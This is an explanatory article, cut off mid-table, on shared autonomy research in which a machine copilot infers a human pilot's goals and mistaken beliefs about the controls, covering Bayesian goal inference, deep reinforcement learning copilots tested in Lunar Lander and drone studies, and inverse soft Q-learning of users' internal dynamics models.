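# Sergey Levine and Siddharth Reddy on inferring human beliefs and shared autonomy

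## Why do a person's mistaken beliefs matter to a machine that tries to help?

In shared autonomy, a person and a machine together control one system, such as a robot arm, a prosthetic limb or a drone, and the machine does not know the person's goal. The person gives commands, and the machine may adjust them before the system carries them out. Researchers often call the person the pilot and the machine the copilot. To adjust a command usefully, the copilot has to infer the pilot's goal, mainly from the commands themselves. A pilot who misunderstands how the system responds therefore controls it badly and also gives the copilot misleading evidence about the goal.

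Siddharth Reddy took up this problem as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. His advisors, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine, had pitched a shared autonomy project to him on a visit in March 2017. In 2018 the three published two papers that take nearly opposite approaches to the problem. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents a copilot that learns from experience which adjustments lead to success, without a model of the pilot. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* presents a method that infers a pilot's mistaken belief about the controls by treating the pilot's errors as actions that would be sensible if the belief were true.

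*Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning* (Reddy, 2018), a plain-language article about the first paper, gives the example of a pilot who remotely flies a drone through its onboard camera to follow a herd of animals. The pilot may change priorities, for example if one animal turns out to be injured, and the machine can't observe that intention directly. Unfamiliar flight dynamics and network delay make the drone hard to fly. If the pilot also believed that the drone stops as soon as they release the stick, when in fact it coasts, they would overshoot repeatedly, always in the direction of travel.

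### States, actions and Q-values

Both papers describe control in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. A drone's state, for example, is its position, velocity and orientation. An action is a command that the system can carry out at one moment. The dynamics are the rules by which actions change the state. They are written $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ represents what the user wants by scoring each such step. A policy is a rule for acting that assigns a probability to every action in every state.

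The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Later rewards usually count for less: a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay, so that at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value. Q-values obey a relation between one step and the next:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

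Here $V(s')$ is the value of being in the next state, and the expectation is over the next states possible under $T$. Because the Q-values depend on $T$, someone who plans with the wrong dynamics gets the wrong Q-values and may choose a bad action even if their reasoning is sound. The two papers depend on the distinction between how actions actually change the state (the real dynamics) and how the user believes, or acts as if they believe, actions change it (the user's internal dynamics model).

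### The hidden-goal formulation

The 2018 papers started from the approach of Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*. Many earlier systems guessed the single most likely goal and helped with that one, often giving more help as confidence rose. This works poorly on a cluttered table, where a hand moving forward could be heading for any of several objects. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) observed in a later version of the work, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, that confidence in one goal may come only when the user has nearly reached it.

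Javdani and colleagues instead made the goal a hidden part of the state. The robot's own state $x$ is in plain view, the goal $g$ is not, and every command $u$ from the user is a clue to it. Control problems of this kind, with part of the state out of sight, go by the name of partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. The machine begins with a probability for each candidate goal. At each command it computes how probable that command would have been under each goal in turn, and then updates by Bayes' rule:

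$$p(g \mid u_0,\dots,u_t) \propto p(g)\prod_{i=0}^{t} \pi_g(u_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\pi_g$ is the policy that a user with goal $g$ would follow. Only the user's commands count as evidence. If the robot's own movements counted too, a robot that drove towards the cup would grow ever surer that the user wanted the cup.

To choose an action, the machine averages each action's expected cost over all the goals, weighting each goal by its current probability. If two objects lie ahead, the robot can move forward even when both are equally likely to be the goal, because moving forward serves either one. Finding the exact best action is intractable, so the machine uses this average as a shortcut. The shortcut amounts to assuming that the machine will learn the true goal at the next step, hence "hindsight optimization" in the title.

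Ten people then used two joysticks to make a robot arm grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They finished faster and with less input than under a standard method that predicted one goal and blended its help with their commands. They still tended to prefer the standard method, though the difference was not statistically significant, and one participant disliked the feeling that the new method had a mind of its own. Participants who preferred blending had often been steering against the assistance, so the faster method somewhat reduced their sense of control.

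The formulation requires knowing in advance the dynamics, the set of possible goals, and the user's policy given a goal. Reddy and colleagues saw a problem with each. An accurate model of the dynamics can be harder to learn than the task itself. A fixed list of goals leaves out those that a person can recognise on sight but cannot easily specify. As for the user's policy, real users can be systematically wrong, and goal inference then fails to recover what they intended.

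### Slips and consistent errors

The customary user policy describes someone sensible but noisy. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q(s,a'))}$$

Researchers call such a user Boltzmann-rational or noisily rational. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliable the user is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that choices are uniformly random when $\beta$ is zero and approach perfection as it grows. If three actions have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, then at $\beta = 1$ the user picks them about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time, so worse mistakes are less frequent. Reddy, Dragan and Levine leave $\beta$ out, which is the same as setting it to 1. They also use a "soft" Q-value, computed by assuming that the user will keep choosing in this noisy way.

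Suppose the coasting drone has two landing pads ahead of it in a line, one near and one far, and the copilot has an accurate model of the drone's dynamics. Shortly before the near pad, a pilot who understands the drone should already be braking if they want that pad, and still pushing forward if they want the far one. Suppose also that the copilot's model of the pilot gives the sensible command a probability of 80 per cent and the other command 20 per cent. Each braking command then multiplies the odds on the near pad by four, and each push divides them by four. In ten commands, a pilot who wants the near pad and understands the drone, but sometimes slips, will brake about eight times and push about twice. The two pushes cancel two of the braking commands, and the remaining six move the odds from even to 4,096 to 1, correctly favouring the near pad.

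The pilot with the false belief also wants the near pad but sees no reason to brake yet, so they push eight times and brake twice. The same arithmetic gives odds of 4,096 to 1 in favor of the far pad. More evidence strengthens this wrong conclusion. After twenty commands in the same proportion, the odds pass 16 million to 1, and a copilot acting on them would speed the drone over the near pad, where the pilot hoped to land.

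Assuming a noisier pilot does not correct the copilot's error. Halving $\beta$ in this example cuts the factor per command from four to two, but ten commands still favor the wrong pad by 64 to 1. Lowering $\beta$ further makes the copilot less confident, but it still favors the wrong pad until $\beta = 0$, where the commands carry no information. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) points out that no positive value of $\beta$ makes the noisy model fit a person with a systematic bias, even if that person is noisily rational according to their own biased view.

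Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, trace the failure to an assumption of independence. In their example, a person can walk to work by any of three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. With the person's reward function held fixed, the noisy-user model still predicts route B for day five with high confidence. It treats each choice as independent of earlier ones given the current state, so no number of past detours can change the prediction. But people tend to repeat the same action in the same situation, whether from habit, bias or something else, and a copilot would need to notice that repetition.

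Researchers have studied how much a person's biases can mislead a machine, mostly in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour (guessing a goal is a simple case). Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases, including an exaggerated belief in their own control over random events. Treating such a person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. But with the correct model of the bias, some biased behaviour revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did, because rational people with different wants sometimes act alike where biased people do not. The study had to use simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the answer, so it remains unclear how often real biases are bad enough to matter.

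Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the user can produce a large error in the inferred reward, but their construction is contrived: it alters the user's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. Under a smoothness condition on how behaviour varies with reward, they proved that the expected squared error in the reward's parameters grows at most in proportion to the error in the user model. For mistaken dynamics they bounded that model error, in turn, by

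$$\frac{2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, and $\Delta_P$ the widest gap between the dynamics that the user believes in and those that the machine attributes to them. So a slightly wrong belief should do limited harm. The guarantee is a loose one, though. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the denominator alone multiplies the gap by 10,000, and a belief such as "the drone stops when I let go" is not slightly wrong.

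### Where a mistaken belief enters

Reddy and colleagues argue that consistent errors can come from mistaken beliefs. They point to everyday cases, such as hitting a tennis ball into the net or skidding on an icy road, in which someone acts on a simplified picture of the world and gets a result they didn't intend. They also cite a 1981 study by Alfonso Caramazza, Michael McCloskey and Bert Green, which found that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects move, the same mistake as in the coasting drone example.

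Reddy (2022), in *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, his doctoral dissertation, sets this idea in a wider scheme. Cognitive scientists are still cataloguing human biases, he argues, so no single model could cover them all. He assumes instead that people act nearly optimally given what they believe, and asks where false beliefs can get in. His model of the user has two such places:

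$$p(a_t \mid \text{history}) = \int \frac{\exp(Q(s_t,a_t))}{\sum_{a}\exp(Q(s_t,a))}\; b_\theta(s_t \mid \text{history})\,ds_t$$

The history is what the user has observed and done so far. The term $b_\theta$ is the user's resulting belief about the current state. The fraction is the noisy-user model from before, except that its Q-values now come from the user's internal dynamics model.

An error in $b_\theta$ is an error of perception. For example, a pilot watching a delayed video feed may think the drone is where it was half a second ago and give a command suited to that position. An error in the internal dynamics model is an error of planning, as when the pilot knows where the drone is but is wrong about how it will respond to the stick. Either error can cause the same crash, but they call for different help. The machine can address an error of perception by changing what the user sees,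 and an error of planning by changing the user's command.

Reddy's dissertation gives each kind of error its own chapter. Chapter 2, on perception, comes from later work on altered observations, and chapter 3, on planning, is the 2018 belief-inference paper. Chapter 4 covers the learned copilot, which corrects actions without assuming either kind of error. Reddy offers it for cases where the designer does not know a user's biases or would rather not guess. Dragan and Levine, who co-authored both 2018 papers, co-chaired the dissertation committee.

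### The Lunar Lander game

Most of the experiments in this line of work use Lunar Lander, a video game descended from a 1979 Atari title. The player tries to land a spacecraft between two flags without crashing or flying out of bounds. The craft has two side thrusters and a main engine. The player can steer left, right or not at all, with the main engine on or off, which gives six possible actions. In the version that Reddy and colleagues used for the learned copilot, the state is eight numbers: two each for position and velocity, one each for angle and rate of turn, and one for whether each leg touches the ground. The game runs at 50 frames a second for at most 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, and an episode ends early if the craft crashes, leaves the area or comes to rest on the ground.

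The landing site moves from one episode to the next. The player can see the flags, but the learned copilot's state does not include them, which gives the game its hidden goal. (The belief-inference study used nine fixed sites, each of which counted as a separate task.)

The game also seems to bring out mistaken beliefs. Reddy and colleagues noted that people play as though they underestimate the strength of gravity, and so hit the ground often. Hong and colleagues saw much the same in ten players of their own version, who tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the pad. Both groups were interpreting how people played. Neither reports asking players what they believed about gravity, and a player who was slow at the controls would also come down too hard.

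## Can a copilot help without modelling what the user believes?

A copilot that learns only from results does not need to know whether a player who comes down too hard misjudges gravity or is slow at the controls. It can learn to fire the main engine early if doing so tends to end in a landing with this player. Reddy and colleagues built the copilot in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* this way, without a model of the dynamics, a list of goals or a model of the user.

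### How the copilot learns

At each step the copilot receives its own sensor readings $s_t$ and the pilot's command $a^h_t$, joined into one list of numbers:

$$\tilde{s}_t = \begin{bmatrix} s_t \\ a^h_t \end{bmatrix}$$

A small neural network takes this list and estimates a Q-value for each action the copilot could take. The pilot's command gives the network an extra observation. In Lunar Lander, a command to steer left is evidence that the flags, which only the pilot can see, are to the left. The network learns only which actions have tended to lead to high reward after a "left" command in a given state, without working out a probability for each landing site.

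The reward has two parts:

$$R(s,a,s') = R_{\text{general}}(s,a,s') + R_{\text{feedback}}(s,a,s')$$

The designer writes the general part of the reward, which covers what any pilot would want. For Lunar Lander, it penalised speed and tilt. The feedback part depends on what this pilot wants. The copilot has no formula for this part and only receives its value, which could come from a button the user presses once per attempt to report success or failure. In Lunar Lander, the feedback was a large bonus for landing at the right site and a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds.

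The copilot learns its Q-values by a method called Q-learning. It stores every step it has experienced, and after each episode it goes back over a sample of them, moving each estimate towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\tilde{s}',a')$$

This is the reward that followed the action, plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The actual program used two copies of the network, one to pick the next action and an older one to score it. The copilot updates the network only after each episode, because updating after every step could make the controls lag. Q-learning also allows the copilot to learn from actions it would not have chosen, so it can let the pilot's commands through and still learn from the results.

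The drone pilot described earlier keeps pushing forward when they should be braking. If this pilot always wants the near pad, the copilot can correct the error without representing the belief behind it. If it sometimes brakes despite the push, and those flights end well, it will learn to assign a higher value to braking after a push at that spot. But if the pilot sometimes wants the far pad and pushes there too, the same readings call for two different actions, and the copilot can learn only the one with the higher average reward.

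Earlier commands might help separate the two cases, but this copilot receives only the current command. Reddy and colleagues acknowledged that inferring intent generally requires memory, though they found that a copilot without it worked better on their tasks.

### When the copilot overrides the pilot

A copilot that always took the action with the highest Q-value would ignore the pilot much of the time. People steer by watching what their last command did and correcting for it. If the craft stops responding, their commands get worse, and the copilot loses its only evidence about the goal. Reddy and colleagues rejected some popular learning algorithms partly because these give no guarantee about how often the machine will ignore the user.

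Their copilot instead takes the action closest to the command among those that are good enough. To decide which actions qualify, it first subtracts the lowest Q-value in the current state from all the others, giving $Q'$. An action $a$ is good enough if

$$Q'(\tilde{s},a) \geq (1-\alpha)\,Q'(\tilde{s},a^*)$$

where $a^*$ is the best action and the tolerance $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1. In Lunar Lander, closeness means how many of the two settings, steering and main engine, match the pilot's.

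Suppose $Q'$ is 10 for the best action and 7 for the pilot's command. With $\alpha = 0.6$, an action must score at least 4, so the copilot executes the command. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the minimum is 8, so the copilot replaces the command with the closest action that scores at least that much. Only the best action qualifies at $\alpha = 0$, and every action qualifies at $\alpha = 1$.

The subtraction is needed because Q-values can be negative. If they ranged from −20 to −10, half of the best value would be −5, and even the best action would fall below that threshold. After the subtraction, they range from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5.

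But the subtraction makes the test depend on where an action's value falls between the lowest and the highest, even when those two are close. If all six actions are almost equally good, the worst still gets a $Q'$ of zero, and the copilot blocks it at any tolerance below 1, even though it is almost as good as the best.

### Simulated pilots

Reddy and colleagues first tested the copilot with three simulated pilots. The laggy pilot plays well but repeats its previous action 85 per cent of the time. The noisy pilot also plays well but acts at random on 30 per cent of steps. The sensor pilot steers towards the landing site but does not account for gravity and never fires the main engine.

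| Simulated pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot | Tolerance (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 0.150 | 0.287 | 0.750 | 0.186 | 0.8 |
| Noisy | 0.150 | 0.240 | 0.700 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| Sensor | 0.000 | 0.060 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.2 |

The copilot alone landed at the right site in 2.6 per cent of episodes and crashed in 15.6 per cent. The combined teams landed better than either member alone, but the crash rate changed more. With the laggy pilot, more than half of the assisted episodes ended in neither a success nor a crash.

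The sensor pilot is the nearest of the three to a person with a mistaken belief, since it flies as if there were no gravity. (Reddy and colleagues had a different idea in mind: a user who is only willing to point the way.) It gained the least in success. A second experiment gave a more encouraging result. Reddy and colleagues trained a copilot with each kind of pilot, and one with a pilot that did nothing, and then tried every copilot with every pilot for 100 episodes. The table shows the success rates:

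| Copilot trained with | Flying with no active pilot | With sensor pilot | With laggy pilot | With noisy pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No active pilot | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Sensor pilot | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Laggy pilot | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Noisy pilot | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The laggy pilot did about equally well with every copilot, including one that had never flown with an active pilot. With 100 episodes, the differences between copilots for this pilot could be due to chance. The sensor pilot succeeded 46 per cent of the time with the copilot trained on it, and at most 10 per cent with the others. This suggests that general skill at staying upright is enough to help a pilot who is only slow, but a pilot who makes consistent errors needs a copilot that has practised with that kind of error.

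The 46 per cent needs careful interpretation, though. It is far above the 6 per cent for the same pairing in the first experiment. The gap may come from a different tolerance, or from the feedback reward, which Reddy and colleagues reshaped to help the sensor pilot in another test. The copilot trained with the sensor pilot also landed 18 per cent of the time with no active pilot, so it may simply have been better at flying.

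A third experiment tested whether the copilot would do better with an explicit guess at the goal. One version received a landing site inferred by Bayes' rule from a model of the pilot, and another received a site predicted by a network trained on the pilot's past flights. Both beat the raw command, and the Bayesian version did best, though the benefit varied with the tolerance. Reddy and colleagues concluded that a designer who has an approximately correct user model should use it. They ran this comparison with the laggy pilot, whose commands are close enough to optimal for standard goal inference to work. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the Bayesian version would work with a pilot like the sensor pilot, whose errors the model does not describe.

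### Human pilots

After 20 practice episodes, twelve people played Lunar Lander for 30 episodes alone and 30 with the copilot. The standard game was too difficult for people, so Reddy and colleagues strengthened the lander's legs. They first trained the copilot without a pilot, then refined it on data from the player. They chose a tolerance of 0.6 by judgement, to suit the difficulty of the game and the skill of an average player. When the player pressed nothing, the tolerance dropped to 0 and the copilot flew by itself. Players who wanted to do nothing could press a separate key to signal this.

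Every participant landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot. The human-copilot teams also landed more often than the copilot alone. They crashed more often than it did, which makes sense because a copilot that does not know where to land can avoid a crash by not landing.

People in the study were tested only with copilots refined on their own play, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning an individual's errors and how much from steadying the craft, which would help anybody. The players' survey answers, which Reddy reports in his dissertation, suggest that more of it came from steadying the craft. On average, they rated the copilot's help in avoiding crashes at 6.17 out of 7 and its help in landing between the flags at 4.83.

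The highest rating in that survey, 6.75, went to the statement "I play differently with the copilot than without the copilot". Reddy and colleagues listed this adaptation among their open problems. A copilot trained on how someone flies alone may be learning behaviour that changes once it starts helping.

The second human study used a real drone. The pilot saw only the view from the drone's camera and had to land on a small pad with the camera pointing at one of four objects, such as a red chair. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the camera had to face. Four people flew 20 episodes in each condition. They landed successfully far more often with the copilot's help. They again crashed less than when flying alone, but more than the copilot did alone. Reddy and colleagues called this evidence "mainly anecdotal" because of the small sample.

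The settings also limit what the drone study can show. The tolerance was 1 whenever the pilot pressed a key and 0 otherwise. At a tolerance of 1, the formula treats every action as good enough, including the pilot's own command, so the copilot never overrode an active command. It flew the drone only when the pilot let go. The pilots soon began turning the camera towards the object themselves and then leaving the copilot to find the pad. All four gave the copilot full marks for help in landing on the pad, but an average of only 2.25 out of 7 for help in pointing the camera. The study is good evidence for dividing a task between a person and a machine, but it provides little evidence about correcting a person's mistakes.

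Training time was the weakness that Reddy and colleagues stressed most. In the first simulated experiment, the assisted pilots needed between 236 and 800 episodes. At up to 20 seconds each, 800 episodes could take a person almost four and a half hours. Training in simulation first reduces this burden, but it requires a good simulator and a general reward that is informative without a user.

### Learning from less feedback

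Reddy, Dragan and Levine later tried to build interfaces that required less of the user. In *ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022), which all three worked on, people directed a simulated robot arm with their eye gaze, captured by a webcam. Before any user was involved, the arm practised tasks such as flipping switches. The interface then only had to learn which practised behaviour matched a given gaze, and users gave feedback only by pressing a button to indicate success or failure.

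The method learned from failures by assuming that a user who fails will try the same task again until it works. The eventual success shows what the user wanted, which turns the failed attempts into labelled examples. In tests with simulated users, the full method succeeded 83 per cent of the time on the switches, against 54 per cent when it discarded failures and zero when it skipped the practice phase. In the study with 12 people, most did better with the method than with a fixed interface after about 11 minutes of use. However, a designer had to supply the practice tasks and their rewards, so the method needed some of the prior knowledge that the 2018 copilot did without.

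Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, removed the feedback as well. They assumed that people give less erratic commands when an interface makes sense to them. Their method scores an interface by the mutual information between the user's command $x_t$ and the change of state that follows, which is the sum of two quantities:

$$I(x_t;(s_t,s_{t+1})) = I(s_t;x_t) + I(x_t;s_{t+1}\mid s_t)$$

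The first measures how closely the user's commands depend on the situation, and the second measures how much the commands influence what happens next. A keyboard with shuffled letters shows why the first is needed. Each key still produces exactly one letter, so the typist has as much influence as before, but they no longer know which key to press.

As a check, Reddy and colleagues applied this score to data from earlier studies, including the 2018 Lunar Lander experiment. At first, players who did better in that experiment had lower scores, the opposite of what the score was meant to show. The copilot had prevented crashes by ignoring a large fraction of their commands, which reduced their influence over the next moment. When the researchers instead measured influence over the end of the episode, players who did better had higher scores, because the copilot had kept the craft in the air and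 so given them more influence over where it ended up. This correction requires the designer to know whether a user cares about the next instant or the final outcome.

In one experiment, 12 people used a mouse to move a cursor, but the interface had rotated the mouse's directions by an unknown angle. The interface tended to settle on either no rotation or a half turn. People don't ordinarily expect a half turn, but it is simple enough for them to learn and reverse. The method succeeded there partly because people revised their beliefs about the controls.

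Levine and Dragan returned to the problem with Vivek Myers and others in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Their assistant learns to predict later states with and without knowing the human's action. It earns reward when the action changes the prediction, meaning that the person's choices have consequences. This avoids guessing what the person wants, but it does not by itself ensure that the person understands which choice leads where. As with the shuffled keyboard, choices can have consequences that the person doesn't expect.

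### Teleoperation in 2026

*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a design similar to the 2018 one to robots that people operate remotely. It trains a copilot for tasks such as threading a nut and meshing gears, with clearances under a millimetre. The reward is similarly split into general terms, such as a penalty for excessive force, and a bonus for success. The copilot has no explicit model of the user's intent. It adds a small correction to each command instead of choosing whether to replace it.

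The copilot does need a stand-in for the human during training, which takes place in simulation. The stand-in draws on less than five minutes of recorded real operation. At each step, it finds moments similar to the present one and replays a short run of the commands that followed. The quality of this stand-in mattered a great deal. In simulated nut threading, the copilot raised average progress on the task from 0.16 to 0.81 when it worked with the pilot it had trained with. With a neural-network pilot trained by imitation, progress rose only from 0.03 to 0.21. A copilot trained with that imitating pilot was almost useless at nut threading with any pilot. In peg insertion, working with the copilot lowered an expert simulated pilot's progress from 0.99 to 0.93.

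Sixteen people then used the system on a real robot arm. Twelve novices worked with gears and pegs, and four experienced operators threaded nuts. Success rates rose on all three tasks, by up to 30 per cent on nut threading, and users reported a lower workload. Sha and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by its assumption that people behave the same with the copilot as without it. Lunar Lander players had raised the same issue in 2018.

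Other recent systems start from a large pretrained model that can already carry out many tasks. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to move the arm towards an object that the user has named aloud, then asks the user to take over for the grasp or release, where these models often fail. The user can also step in by moving the joystick. As with the 2018 drone, the user's input determines when the machine stops acting alone, but here the model continues to shape the motion.

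Users may not find a copilot helpful even when it knows their goal. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems in a study where 12 people used a joystick to make a robot arm do household tasks. One system, SAPS, blends the user's commands with the actions of a pretrained model. Users told it their goal in words, yet they complained that it "often resisted their inputs", and eight of the 12 ranked it last. Another, CASPER, infers the goal and then carries out the whole task. Users said it kept interrupting them with wrong predictions.

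Eleven of the 12 people preferred Fu and colleagues' own system, in which a language model keeps proposing new candidate goals as the scene changes. The system gives the user's input a weight of nine tenths and the robot's suggestion one tenth, and it gives no help when the user's movements fit none of the candidates. People finished no faster with it than with the joystick alone, but they spent less of that time steering.

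## How can a machine infer what a person wrongly believes about the controls?

The drone pilot who expects an instant stop will still be pushing forward just short of the near pad, whether they want that pad or the far one. A copilot that accounted for this belief would not treat the push as evidence that the pilot wants the far pad. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* presents a way to infer such a belief from the pilot's commands.

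Machines usually learn dynamics from a log of states and actions by fitting a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Reddy and colleagues could not learn the user's expectations this way, because the log records only what happened. When the pilot releases the stick expecting the drone to stop, the log records the drone coasting. The only evidence of the expected stop is that the pilot released the stick so late.

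Their method infers the user's beliefs about the controls from such decisions. The user carries out tasks with known reward functions, such as flying to a marked pad. The machine searches for an internal dynamics model under which the user's actions would have been nearly optimal. This assumes that the user's beliefs stay fixed, which Reddy and colleagues consider reasonable for someone who has practised with a system but still finds it unintuitive.

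### Inverse soft Q-learning

Suppose the user carries out $n$ tasks, numbered $i = 1,\dots,n$. Each task has its own reward function $R_i$ and therefore its own Q-values $Q_i$, but the user has the same internal dynamics model $T$ in all of them. The soft Bellman equation connects the three:

$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\right], \qquad V_i(s) = \log \sum_{a'} \exp(Q_i(s,a'))$$

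This has the same form as the earlier relation between one step and the next, except that the next state $s'$ is the one the user expects. As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The soft value $V_i(s)$ is somewhat higher than the best Q-value in the state, and the difference is larger when several actions are almost equally good.

A planner would start from $T$ and $R_i$, compute the Q-values and then choose actions. Inverse soft Q-learning starts from $R_i$ and the actions, and adjusts $T$. It does not solve the equation afresh for every candidate belief. Instead it adjusts the belief and the Q-values together and penalises any mismatch between them, by minimising this cost:

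$$c(\theta,\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} -\log \pi_{\theta_i}(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int_{\mathcal{S}}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}} \delta_{\theta_i,\phi}(s,a)^2\,ds$$

$\theta_i$ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the Q-values for task $i$, and $\phi$ is the set that determines the internal dynamics model. These numbers may be entries in a table or weights in a neural network. $D_i$ is the set of states and actions recorded on task $i$, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all actions. The noisy-user model gives $\pi_{\theta_i}(a \mid s)$, the probability of an action under the current Q-values. The mismatch $\delta_{\theta_i,\phi}(s,a)$ is the left side of the soft Bellman equation minus the right, and the constant $\rho$ sets how much this mismatch counts.

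The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to the user's actions. An algorithm could minimise that term alone by giving every recorded action a high Q-value, but this would reveal nothing about the user's beliefs. The penalty requires the Q-values to follow from one belief about the dynamics across all tasks.

In a continuous state space, the algorithm cannot check the equation everywhere, so Reddy and colleagues checked it at a sample of states that a random policy had reached. They also assumed that the user expects a single definite outcome from each action. One conference reviewer of the paper judged the penalty approach simple and sound but "rather inefficient and unstable".

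Earlier methods had inferred internal models in more restricted settings. In *Learning an internal dynamics model from control demonstration*, Golub, Chase and Yu (2013) inferred the internal models of rhesus monkeys controlling a brain-computer interface. Their method assumed linear dynamics, a quadratic reward, and delayed sensory feedback, so that the monkeys acted on an internal estimate of the state that could differ from the true one. In *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions*, Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2015) inferred students' misconceptions by comparing a fixed list of candidate beliefs. Related work used the results to choose hints and feedback. Inverse soft Q-learning does not require linear dynamics or a list of candidates, at least in principle.

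### Swapped keys

Suppose a user has two keys, "left" and "right", and the machine knows the target is on the right. The user presses "left" five times. Suppose also that the Q-value is 1 for the key the user believes will help and 0 for the other. If the user understands the keys correctly, the noisy-user model gives each "left" press a probability of $1/(e+1)$, or about 27 per cent. If the user believes the keys are swapped, the probability is $e/(e+1)$, or about 73 per cent. Each press is therefore $e$ times as likely if the user believes the keys are swapped, and the five presses together are $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely.

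But beliefs other than swapped keys could also explain the user's actions. For example, the user might think that "left" jumps straight to this target and that "right" does nothing. With only one training task, the algorithm may settle on such a belief. In the extreme case Reddy and colleagues describe, the fitted model always predicts the best possible next state for that task, whatever the user does.

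One remedy is to use several tasks. If the target moves to the left, a user who believes the keys are swapped will press "right". A belief that "right" does nothing cannot explain this, and the algorithm has to find one belief that fits both tasks.

The other remedy, the action intent prior, limits what the user can believe. It assumes that the user expects each command to have the effect that some available command really has:

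$$T_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{a^{\text{int}}\in\mathcal{A}} T^{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a^{\text{int}})\, f_\phi(a^{\text{int}} \mid s,a)$$

$T^{\text{real}}$ is the real dynamics, and $f_\phi(a^{\text{int}} \mid s,a)$ is the probability that a user who gives command $a$ wants the effect of command $a^{\text{int}}$. For a user who believes the keys are swapped, $f_\phi$ maps "left" to "right" and "right" to "left". The prior rules out the jump to the target, because no key really does that. But it also rules out the drone pilot's belief, because no command stops a moving drone at once.

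Now suppose the machine does not know where the target is. A person who wants to go right but believes the keys are swapped presses "left" with a probability of 73 per cent, and so does a person who wants to go left and has correct beliefs about the keys. The machine cannot tell these two explanations apart from key presses alone, however many it observes. Statisticians call such a problem unidentifiable.

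Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

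Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring simple explanations would not rule out such contrived planners, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. One absurd explanation is that the person wants nothing and just acts this way. Another is that the person only ever wants to do exactly what they are doing at that moment.

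Reversing both the reward and the planner also makes the program only slightly longer, so "wants this and pursues it" is about as simple as "wants the opposite and works against it". This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the sensible explanation the shortest.

Observing the person in more situations need not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which it cannot get from observation alone. Reddy and colleagues assume that they know the reward on the training tasks and that people plan well given their beliefs. Their algorithm can in principle run without known rewards, but they found that the correct internal dynamics were then usually too difficult to learn.

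### Simulated users with false beliefs

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, whose beliefs they could set. In one environment, the user tried to reach a target on a 7-by-7 grid by moving up, down, left or right. Any of the 49 squares could be the target, so there were up to 49 training tasks, each with 1,000 demonstrations.

One user had the four moves scrambled the same way everywhere. For another, the scrambling depended on location, so "left" might move them down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half. The algorithm learned both users' beliefs better as the number of tasks grew, and it did better when the scrambling was the same everywhere. The action intent prior also helped in that case, but its effect was mixed when the scrambling varied.

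In the other environment, the user steered a point across a square with four arrow keys. Along each axis, with position $x$, velocity $v$ and key input $u$, the real dynamics and the user's belief were:

| | Next position | Next velocity |
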